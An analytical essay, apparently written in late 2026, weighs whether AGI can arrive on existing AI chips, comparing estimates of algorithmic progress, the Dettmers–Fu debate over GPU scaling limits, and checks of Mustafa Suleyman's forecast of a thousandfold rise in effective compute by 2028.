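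The measured gain also depends on the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study in which Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a famous 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold. The gain would have looked smaller with an easier target, because early programs could have reached it with a little more compute, and almost unlimited with a harder one, which early methods might never have reached. Recent benchmarks are also biased toward later models, whose developers are more likely to have trained for them.

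Even the figure of 3 times a year rests on a doubtful assumption, because the 2024 study treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low, and Ho conceded that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower than his paper estimated.

Some of the agreement between estimates is also accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is from the 2024 study of errors in predicting text, the second is a guess of about fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is based on the prices that companies charge for using models. Each could be right or wrong independently of the others. Improvement of anywhere from 3-fold to 10-fold a year fits the observational evidence on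 the first arrival of a new ability reasonably well, and a lower rate is quite possible.

### A chip generation in months of software progress

These rates make it possible to express the gain from a new chip as an amount of time. On the rounded figures given earlier, the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 3.3 times as fast as the A100, and the GB200 does it 2.5 times as fast as the H100. The time that better software needs to provide the same gain is

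months = 12 × ln(chip gain) / ln(yearly software gain)

If software improves 3 times a year, a chip gain of 2.5 to 3.3 times equals 10 to 13 months of software progress. If it improves 6 times a year, the same gain equals 6 to 8 months. Nvidia's new chip families arrive 22 to 24 months apart, so by either estimate software contributes more than chip speed between one family and the next. At the slower rate, two of Suleyman's generations would equal 20 to 26 months of software progress, and five would equal about 4.2 to 5.4 years.

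Suleyman's estimate of five to seven years presumably assumed that software would keep improving along with the chips. If so, AGI would take longer without new chips. If software improves threefold a year, 23 months with a new chip family bring as much progress as 33 to 36 months without one. If his estimate assumed that rate and a fixed number of chips, it would become roughly seven to eleven years on today's hardware. With sixfold software improvement a year, it would become a little over six to nine and a half years. The case for current hardware is therefore a good argument that AGI is possible without new chips, but a weaker argument that new chips won't bring it sooner.

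The conversion counts only arithmetic. A better training method doesn't give a rack more memory, but it may allow a smaller model to do the same job, and falling prices suggest that this happens. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and other researchers in which the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. If that continues, a model that is too slow or expensive on a GB200 rack today could have an equally capable successor that runs well on the same rack.

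### Results on fixed hardware

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to a direct test of this argument. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time on one server with eight H100s. The starting program in 2024 took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, a 15-fold speedup in well under a year, and by the end of 2025 it was below two and a half minutes. One large gain came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training. Others came from lower-precision arithmetic, changes to the model's design, and code that kept the chips busier.

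That is much faster than 3 or even 6 times a year, but several things inflate the figure. The model is tiny by current standards, the entrants tune everything to one target, and the original program was simple, with a lot of room for improvement. Entrants can also save time by using the chips more fully, without reducing the number of operations, and utilisation can't rise above 100%. Later gains have been smaller and have taken more code, as one would expect when a program approaches its limits.

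Anthropic runs a related test in which its own models try to speed up code that trains a small AI system. By the company's account, its best model achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. The increase reflects improvement in the AI doing the work, so it doesn't mean that training became 17 times cheaper in eleven months. The test is still relevant to Altman's claim, because software progress on existing chips could speed up if AI systems can improve code that experts have already optimised heavily. But the test starts from unoptimised code, so it can't show whether they can.

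A broader comparison holds training compute fixed instead of the chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From this and related models, Epoch AI derives a rate of improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. One of Scher's readers suggested that the newer model may have learned partly from the output of larger ones, in which case the compute used in its own training run would understate the total needed to produce it. Even so, this comparison is probably better evidence than the speedrun about models that people actually use.

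### Improvements that need a large scale

The most serious objection to this argument is that much of the measured progress may have depended on growing budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the rate of 3 times a year, which compounds to about 22,000 times over roughly a decade. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

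They think most of the remainder comes from inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, they estimated a gain of 352 times from the change of design alone. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to the balance between model size and training data, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

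This makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of Transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the budget, even though it hasn't improved at all relative to last year's Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

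*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two formulas for capability. The usual one is C = A × T, where capability equals the quality of the algorithms times the training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. In the extreme alternative, capability is limited by the smaller of A and T, so on a fixed cluster, better algorithms eventually stop adding capability. The paper overstates the evidence against the usual formula by treating it as conclusive. The LSTMs in the experiments behind that evidence had at most about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out post-training, where many recent gains have occurred.

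The objection is also less damaging to the case for today's hardware than it first appears, because an invention that works best at large scale still delivers its full benefit to a developer already operating at that scale. A developer who had owned a cluster capable of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP since 2012, and never added a chip to it, would have received the whole 3,360-fold gain by 2023, most of it in one jump with the Transformer. The clusters of 2026 can perform tens of thousands of times as much computation, so the next such invention would have plenty of compute to work with. The findings do undermine the smooth trend. On fixed hardware, progress could stall for years until somebody finds another idea as good as the Transformer, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

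Better data may have contributed more to gains in training efficiency than better algorithms. The Transformers GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, but the two designs are too similar to make that plausible. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the rest of the gain came mostly from cleaner, more carefully chosen and increasingly synthetic training text, though he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to matter more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea by combining published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

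Their combined rate was only 1.57 times a year. At that pace, matching a chip gain of 2.5 to 3.3 times would take 24 to 32 months, longer than Nvidia takes to release a new family. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1 times a year, it would take 15 to 19 months. Patel and Han think their experiments were too small to capture everything, and they tested neither synthetic data nor the stages after pre-training. They suspect that new designs were valuable mainly for making much larger training runs possible, rather than for saving compute. They also warn that most of the datasets were selected from the same web scrape, and that more careful selection can bring only limited gains.

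Gains from data fit the current-hardware argument because a cleaner dataset can be used with any chip. Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Such gains may also stay private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a gain of only 7.5 times to methods that the whole industry shares, compared with almost 5,000 times from the growth of compute at the frontier. But it also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If those differences are real, current hardware could be enough for one company and far from enough for another.

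### Compute for finding better algorithms

Even if a better algorithm would run on existing chips, somebody has to discover it, and that takes experiments. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* raises this objection to comparisons like the one with SAT solvers. Running a modern program on an old computer shows that the old computer was capable of more, but not that anyone could have written the program without years of trial and error on newer machines. The commenter argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive.

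Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. An idea like the Transformer may also seem unimpressive until someone tries it in a large training run. In both cases, researchers can find out only by using a lot of compute. Better data may be an exception. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past dataset improvements are of a kind that automated researchers could find simply by trying alternatives and testing the results.

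Economists describe the issue with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a laboratory that can't get more compute can make up for it with more researchers, human or artificial. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and their estimate depends on the model they use. In their baseline, compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity falls to about zero. They had limited data on research compute and wages, so the study can't settle which version is right. It shows that the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

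Later work has concentrated on the possibility that AI systems will do the research themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. In his model two things have to improve fast enough. One is efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems do per unit of compute. The other is capability, the share of research tasks they can do at all, because the tasks left to humans hold up everything else. He defines a return for each:

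efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

In these formulas, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The parameter η measures how strongly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ measures how quickly the same advances shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. The parameter σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one research task can replace another. A return of 1 on efficiency means that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above 1, because the smaller one determines the rate of progress.

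Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he draws the inputs at random from their uncertainty ranges, progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. As in the earlier studies, whose numbers are disputed, the biggest unknown is the yearly rate of efficiency progress, which matters more than all the other inputs together. Progress becomes self-sustaining in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

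His "compute", however, means only the chips that run the AI researchers. He deliberately excludes the compute for experiments and for training new models, so his result doesn't address Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic version. In his overview, Ho weighed the faster estimates of software progress against the dependence on scale. He came to think a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had previously thought, though still possible.

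Researchers could reach AGI on current hardware without an acceleration of that kind if they keep finding improvements for long enough, even at a falling rate. If a shortage of compute for experiments slows them down, a new generation of chips would help, but so would more of the chips they already have.

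## The view that chips have nearly stopped improving

Suleyman's forecast depends on each new generation of chips being much better than the last. Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this is no longer true. He is known for methods of running neural networks on less precise numbers, one of the main ways chips have become faster. In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025, he claimed that the industry had essentially seen its last generation of significant GPU improvements. If he is right, two to five more generations would add very little, and nobody should expect them to produce AGI.

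### Data movement and one-off gains

Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip has to move numbers to the right circuits before it can do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for the arithmetic, but he says the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, the memory on the processor itself. A small cache sits next to the arithmetic circuits, and larger ones sit further away. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. He says a designer could easily fit enough circuits on one chip for 10^19 operations a second, but no memory could supply them with numbers quickly enough.

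Energy measurements support him on this point. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, John Hennessy lists the relative energy use of different operations. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 units, reading the nearest cache takes 10, reading the furthest cache takes 100, and reading a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. The gap is smaller in practice, because one read fetches several numbers and accelerators use more efficient memory, but it is still large.

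According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, chipmakers have relied on features that each help only once. His list begins with 16-bit numbers and tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. It continues with high-bandwidth memory, hardware for copying data in bulk, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but a designer who has already gone down to four has almost none left to remove. He expects any further change of format to save memory at the expense of speed, or the reverse. (His dates are loose. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 already had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory, and its V100 of 2017 had tensor cores.)

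He allows for a few remaining improvements. Memory will get faster, and better packaging will make chips cheaper to produce. Engineers can also improve whole racks, mainly by moving the KV cache between chips more efficiently, but he thinks those gains will run out "maybe 2026, maybe 2027".

This matters for AI because, in his view, steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, he argues, developers could pay for steady progress with roughly steady increases in spending. Without better GPUs, the cost grows exponentially, and he predicted that scaling could continue for one or perhaps two more years before it became physically infeasible.

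Spending has already been growing exponentially for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020 and the growth in training costs at 3.5 times. Cheaper computation therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and bigger budgets contributed the rest. If chips stopped improving, developers would have to increase their spending 5 times a year instead of 3.5 to keep up the same growth in compute. After three years, a training run would be nearly three times as expensive as on the old trend. That would be a serious problem for them, but his argument is wrong to treat the past growth in compute as free.

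His conclusion that AGI will never happen also depends on his definition of it. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can do everything people do, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He says robots follow scaling laws much like those of language models, but data from the physical world costs too much to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and he thinks most of the unsolved tasks, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, aren't worth automating. That explains why a company might not build such a robot, but it doesn't show that the company couldn't. If AGI is defined by mental work, only his argument about hardware applies. Even there he makes a concession that helps Altman, since he thinks small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI have matched the leading models without needing many resources.

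### Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered a week later with an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and leads the kernels team at Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing. Kernels are the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% utilisation, and inference is often in the single digits. Better software could therefore get far more out of the chips that companies already own.

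Raising utilization from 20% to 50% would make the same chip 2.5 times as productive. 16-bit speed rose by the same factor from the H100 to the GB200, so a company could gain the equivalent of a chip generation from the chips it already owns.

A utilisation of 50% may be realistic. ZeroEntropy's *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)* calls 40 to 60% a good result for pre-training in 2026, and the magazine Asterisk put the best utilisation on the A100 at about 60% in 2023. But the starting point may be higher than Fu's figure suggests. In *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes calculated about 37% for one of Fu's two examples. The two figures probably differ because they assume different maximum speeds. DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit numbers, which its chips handle twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so 37% of the 16-bit maximum is about 18% of the 8-bit maximum. Reaching 50%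 of the 8-bit maximum would mean matching the full 16-bit maximum. Reaching 50% of the 16-bit maximum would be much easier, but it would be a gain of only about a third over 37%.

Forecasts of what existing chips can do may also include this gain already. The earlier estimate that a cluster of 200,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two and a half months depends on the chips running at 40% of their 8-bit speed. At 20%, the cluster would need nearly five months.

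Inference is harder to improve because its low utilisation largely comes from the memory problem that Dettmers describes. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a chip generating text for only a few users performs one or two operations for each byte it reads, although it is built for two or three hundred. That alone would keep utilisation below 1% if operators didn't serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* also treats low utilisation as natural for inference. A single-digit figure therefore doesn't prove that programmers have left most of the chip's useful capacity unused.

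They can sometimes reduce the amount of data that has to move. Fu helped to invent FlashAttention, which computes one part of a language model in a way that accesses memory less often. It tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model, although Asterisk warned that most models would gain less. Companies could also leave fewer chips idle. BestHub's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* repeats a claim that xAI used only 11% of its chips' capacity, and mentions that chips sit idle while researchers study their results. The 11% figure is second-hand, so it deserves little weight.

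Fu's improvement can also happen only once. After a developer goes from 20% to 50%, even perfect software could only double the result.

His second argument is that released models lag behind the hardware. In December 2025 people were judging progress by models trained on old chips, and the results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet visible. The delays described earlier support this argument, and GPT-5.3-Codex, trained on GB200 racks, came out two months after his essay. Epoch AI found that past number formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Fu counts training in 4-bit numbers among the gains still to come, so even if 4-bit arithmetic is the last such feature, developers may benefit from it for several more years. That would delay the plateau Dettmers predicts but would not disprove his prediction.

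In January, the two men debated this on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers blamed the "von Neumann bottleneck", the separation of memory and processor in almost every computer, and Fu pointed to the performance still available from better software. They agreed that AI agents were already very useful to programmers. Fu said agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which are some of the hardest code to write. If so, AI itself could help raise utilisation.

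### Performance per dollar and per watt

The claim that GPUs peaked in 2018 is easier to test than the forecasts. Epoch AI estimated the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025. To avoid counting lower precision as a gain, it multiplied each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers being processed. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore shows no improvement.

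By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year overall, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300. Someone who looked only at the first 18 months would have had good reason to think that chips had stopped improving.

The improvement is clearer in individual chips. The A100 scored 0.65 on this scale, the H100 1.00 at its 2025 price, and the GB200 1.76. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of 2.7 from the A100 to the GB200. Lower precision doesn't explain the gain, because the two chips' 16-bit speeds give the same ratio. Neither do tensor cores or high-bandwidth memory, which the A100 already had. The chips came out almost four years apart, so the improvement was about 30% a year, enough to reject the claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018.

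Dettmers has a better case when we look at where the newest gains come from. The table uses the unrounded values of the chip speeds given earlier and Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar.

| Step | Months between launches | Gain in 16-bit speed per chip | Gain in 8-bit speed per chip | Gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 22 | 3.2 times | new format | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
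| H100 to GB200 | 24 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| GB200 to Rubin | 22 | 1.6 times | 3.5 times | no estimate yet |

The gain in 16-bit speed has shrunk at each step. The middle figure overstates the improvement in the silicon, because the GB200 joins two large pieces where the H100 has one, and each piece is only about a quarter faster. Rubin's gain per piece is larger, because it has two pieces like the GB200. But Nvidia devoted most of Rubin's improvement to low-precision arithmetic. If Rubin also costs 1.6 times as much as a GB200, buyers who need 16-bit arithmetic will get no more of it for their money.

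Multiplying by the number of bits won't fully correct for this in the future. Rubin would score 3.5 times as high as the GB200, even though it is only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The GB300's score of 2.33 already has the same problem, since the chip beats the GB200 mainly in 4-bit speed.

Over a longer period, Wing finds that low-precision speed rose at least 56 times from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth rose 11 times. This is weaker evidence that memory can't keep up than it looks, because 16-bit speed rose only about 13 times, and memory bandwidth almost kept pace with that. The remaining factor of about four comes from using 8-bit numbers and building more circuits for them. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, so each byte that a chip reads supplies more of them.

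Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* agrees with Dettmers that most of the easy gains from lower precision are over, but it expects computation to keep getting cheaper because chips also benefit from more transistors and better designs. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman estimates that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year over the long run, excluding the extra gains from tensor cores and lower precision.

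Energy efficiency has also kept improving. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that it doubled every two years. The newer figures may be lower. Epoch AI also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29%. It reports that the B200, which Nvidia released in 2024 and which belongs to the same family as the GB200, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020, or 32% more each year. This improvement is slower than in the past but still steady.

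### Tests on real models

Specifications can mislead in either direction, because a chip may spend most of its time waiting. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared two racks running the same model, DeepSeek R1. The Rubin rack delivered 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200 rack and 5 times as much per dollar. Both racks have 72 chips, so the gain did not come from connecting more of them. The researchers tested early engineering samples and expected the gap to widen. They also noted that the gap would have been larger against the GB200 as it ran in early 2025, which means software had since improved the older rack, as Fu would have predicted.

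Sellers report much larger gains. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, measured 10 times the previous generation's output per megawatt. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 30 times the GB300's output on recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. "Up to" usually refers to the most favourable setting, and the result depends heavily on conversation length and how fast the customer wants answers. The independent figure of about 5 times is safer, and even that is far too large a gain to suggest that meaningful improvement has ended.

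More memory can help a great deal without any new number format. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* found that the GB300 gave 2.31 times the GB200's performance per dollar in the middle of its range, although each chip cost 20% more to own and run. The extra memory allowed the work to be divided more efficiently. In another SemiAnalysis test, ordinary eight-chip servers beat both the GB200 and GB300 racks because the program that distributed requests couldn't keep up. The software left good hardware underused, which is Fu's complaint.

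Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Counting only arithmetic would miss almost half of that growth. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argues on Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the largest gains come from designing models, kernels and chips together, because twofold improvements in each multiply one another. DeepSeek, for example, shaped part of its model to suit Nvidia's H100 family. Such gains need new software and, in many cases, new chips, so they don't fit neatly on either side of the debate.

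### Physical limits

Chips can't improve forever. A transistor is a switch, and as it shrinks, the energy needed to flip it falls. Eventually that energy is no greater than the energy of the random motion of molecules caused by heat, and the transistor starts to switch itself on and off. Asterisk cites an estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometres long, and expected chipmakers to get there by about 2030. Chipmaking is also limited by the ultraviolet light used to print circuits, which can't draw details much finer than its wavelength. An industry planner expected this method to reach its limit around 2029. The cost of a single transistor had already stopped falling in 2011.

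Designers have other options after that. Stacking transistors in layers could increase density at least tenfold by 2030, according to Asterisk. Specialising chips further might give another factor of ten. Switches that use light might be much faster, but they are bulky and remain speculative.

Estimates of how much chips can still improve vary. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted in 2022 that the speed of conventional GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035. In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. At 30 to 40% improvement a year, that would take 16 to 20 years. Neither estimate suggests that chips had already stopped improving by 2025, though 2027, the earliest date in the first, is close to the date Dettmers gives for racks.

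Memory may reach its limits sooner. The middle layers of high-bandwidth memory are hard to cool. Hot memory loses its data faster, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. In 2023 Asterisk reported that more than 12 layers might be infeasible. High-bandwidth memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components also rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This fits Dettmers's prediction that memory would become more expensive relative to computation.

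But forecasts of a memory crisis have been wrong before. An estimate in Asterisk was that if bandwidth kept growing at its old rate, training compute could rise only threefold by 2030 unless developers accepted much longer delays. That estimate used the trend for ordinary memory, whereas Rubin and the H100 use high-bandwidth memory. By 2026, Rubin could read its memory more than five times as fast as the H100 could in 2022.

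### The predictions so far

By December 2026, a year after the essay, its claim that no significant GPU improvements were left had held up poorly. Rubin's fivefold gain per dollar over the GB200 is significant. Dettmers could reply that much of it came from low-precision arithmetic and faster memory, and that he had allowed for faster memory. The small gain in 16-bit speed is also consistent with his view that general improvement is slowing. But a company that runs models has little reason to care which part of the chip lowered its costs.

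His date for racks can't be judged until the end of 2027. Nvidia's next big change to the rack, Kyber, has reportedly slipped to 2028, so progress could pause in 2027 and appear to have ended. If Kyber then brings a large gain, the pause will have been caused by a manufacturing delay.

Scaling has continued past the shorter of his two deadlines. He had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best models were still improving by 14 points a year on its capabilities index, a rate unchanged since late 2024. It also reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5 times a year, while performance per dollar was growing 1.49 times. Most of the growth in computing power therefore came from companies spending more on chips.

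## The view that the amount of hardware matters more than its generation

If companies get most of their extra compute by spending more, the number of chips they can buy and supply with electricity may matter more for AGI than the design of the next chip. On this view, human-level AI needs some large total of compute, and developers will reach that total by building ever bigger clusters from whatever chips are on sale. A new generation provides more compute per dollar and per watt, but it is only one of several ways to increase the total. In 2026 the best-known proponent of this view was Suleyman, who had ruled out AGI on the GB200 in December 2024.

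### How Suleyman's emphasis changed

In 2024 he counted in chip generations and estimated that AGI was five to seven years away. Eleven months later, in a podcast interview, Silicon Valley Girl's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), he called human-level performance at most tasks "quite likely in the next five years", which means by November 2030, the middle of his earlier range. He didn't mention chip generations, and he declined to extend the prediction to all knowledge tasks.

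In early 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026). (Its summary turned "tasks" into "jobs", a distinction he insisted on when Nilay Patel challenged him about the remark in June.)

On 8 April MIT Technology Review published his essay *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026). In it he forecasts "something like another 1,000x in effective compute by the end of 2028". Faster chips are one reason he gives. The others are faster memory, better links between chips, much larger clusters and better algorithms. He also dismisses sceptics who point to the slowing of Moore's law, the old trend for the density of transistors to double about every two years. He had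 been one of those sceptics himself to some extent, since in 2024 he said chips were getting harder to improve. (The magazine's text has a slip. It describes a trillionfold rise in training data, but the numbers are for training compute.)

The essay gives no date for AGI. In a longer version on his website, *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), he expects the extra compute to bring "near human-level agents" that can work on projects for weeks or months. In June he told The Verge that superintelligence was "just around the corner", and that the next few tenfold increases in compute would probably let AI match people on many more tasks. He also thought the field probably needed "a couple more big breakthroughs", and left open whether language models would be enough for full superintelligence.

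He went from counting chip generations to counting total compute, but his date for human-level AI hardly moved. This was a change of emphasis, because in 2024 he already called size the best predictor of what a model can do. He also adopted a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. By June 2026 he defined it as AI that is "as good as most people at most things", and he no longer included physical labour, which had caused much of his scepticism in 2024.

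This does not contradict his remark about the GB200, because a thousandfold increase by 2028 would rely partly on newer chips. His job had also changed after a new contract with OpenAI in October 2025 freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence on its own, and he began assembling clusters to train leading models. He needs very expensive clusters, so he has an interest in arguing for them, which is a good reason to check his numbers.

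### Better chips and more chips

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov compared three training systems: about 24,000 A100s for GPT-4 in 2022, about 100,000 H100s for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2024, and the 400,000 to 500,000 GB200-family chips he expected OpenAI to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The growth in computing power from one system to the next comes from both faster chips and more of them.

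| Step | Total speed | Speed of each chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 14 times | 3.3 times | 4.2 times |
| 2024 to 2026 | 11 times | 2.5 times | 4 to 5 times |
| 2022 to 2026 | about 160 times | 8.3 times | 17 to 21 times |

Total speed grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year, and the number of chips contributed more than their speed in both steps. Better chips still account for about 42% of the growth over the four years, measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same weight. These figures use 16-bit speeds. A developer who switched from 16-bit numbers on the A100 to 8-bit numbers on the GB200 got about 17 times the speed per chip, roughly the same as the gain from having more chips.

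Counting chips understates the role of money, however, because newer chips cost more. Nesov put the full cost of an H100 system, including buildings and networking, at about $45,000 per chip, and that of a GB200 rack at about $4 million, or $55,000 per chip. Compute per dollar therefore doubled in two years, or grew 1.42 times a year, which is close to the long-run trend. Spending on the largest system rose from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion. Of the 11-fold gain in compute between 2024 and 2026, bigger budgets contributed a factor of about 5.5 and cheaper computation a factor of about 2, so spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. This split is more useful for forecasting than one based on chip counts, since a company can spend the same budget on a few expensive chips or many cheap ones.

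Some of Suleyman's own evidence concerns better hardware rather than more of it. He cites a test of training BERT, a small language model, which took 167 minutes on eight V100 chips, 5.5 minutes on eight H100s and 3.4 minutes on eight GB200s. Training became 49 times faster with the same number of chips, although better software contributed too. He describes the oldest and newest results as five years apart, but the V100 came out in 2017 and the GB200 in 2024. The GB200s were only 1.6 times as fast as the H100s on this test, a smaller gain than the increase in raw speed.

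The same test also shows a drawback of relying on more chips. When engineers used 256 H100s instead of eight, training took under 20 seconds. It was 16.5 times as fast with 32 times as many chips, so they lost about half of the extra capacity, mostly to communication between chips. Training a large model still wastes some capacity, but much less, because each chip has more work to do between exchanges.

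### Checking the thousandfold forecast

There are about 2.7 years between Suleyman's essay and the end of 2028, so a thousandfold increase in effective compute requires growth of about 13 times a year:

1,000^(1/2.73) ≈ 12.6

Suleyman cites two trends that would produce the increase he forecasts. The compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 14 each year, or by about 1,400 by the end of 2028. He also mentions that the leading laboratories are expanding their capacity nearly fourfold each year, and using that rate instead of the fivefold one gives an increase of about 750 times. His forecast is therefore a fair extrapolation of the trends he cites.

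The thousand breaks down as follows. Better algorithms supply a factor of about 17, which leaves 58 for physical compute. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, better chips supply 2.5. If developers move from the GB200 to Rubin and do all their training in 8-bit numbers, better chips supply 3.5, or perhaps 4 with some further improvement. The remaining factor of 15 to 23 has to come from buying more chips, running them for longer, or moving chips from other work to training. In round numbers:

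1,000 ≈ 17 (algorithms) × 3 (better chips) × 20 (more chips and longer runs)

If chips stopped improving now and everything else continued as before, the thousandfold gain would arrive only five to eight months late. The next chip generation makes little difference to the total over such a short period, which is good evidence that the amount of hardware matters more than its generation. The calculation leaves out a rack's memory and speed, which determine how large a model its owner can run comfortably. It also assumes that somebody will pay for the factor of 20.

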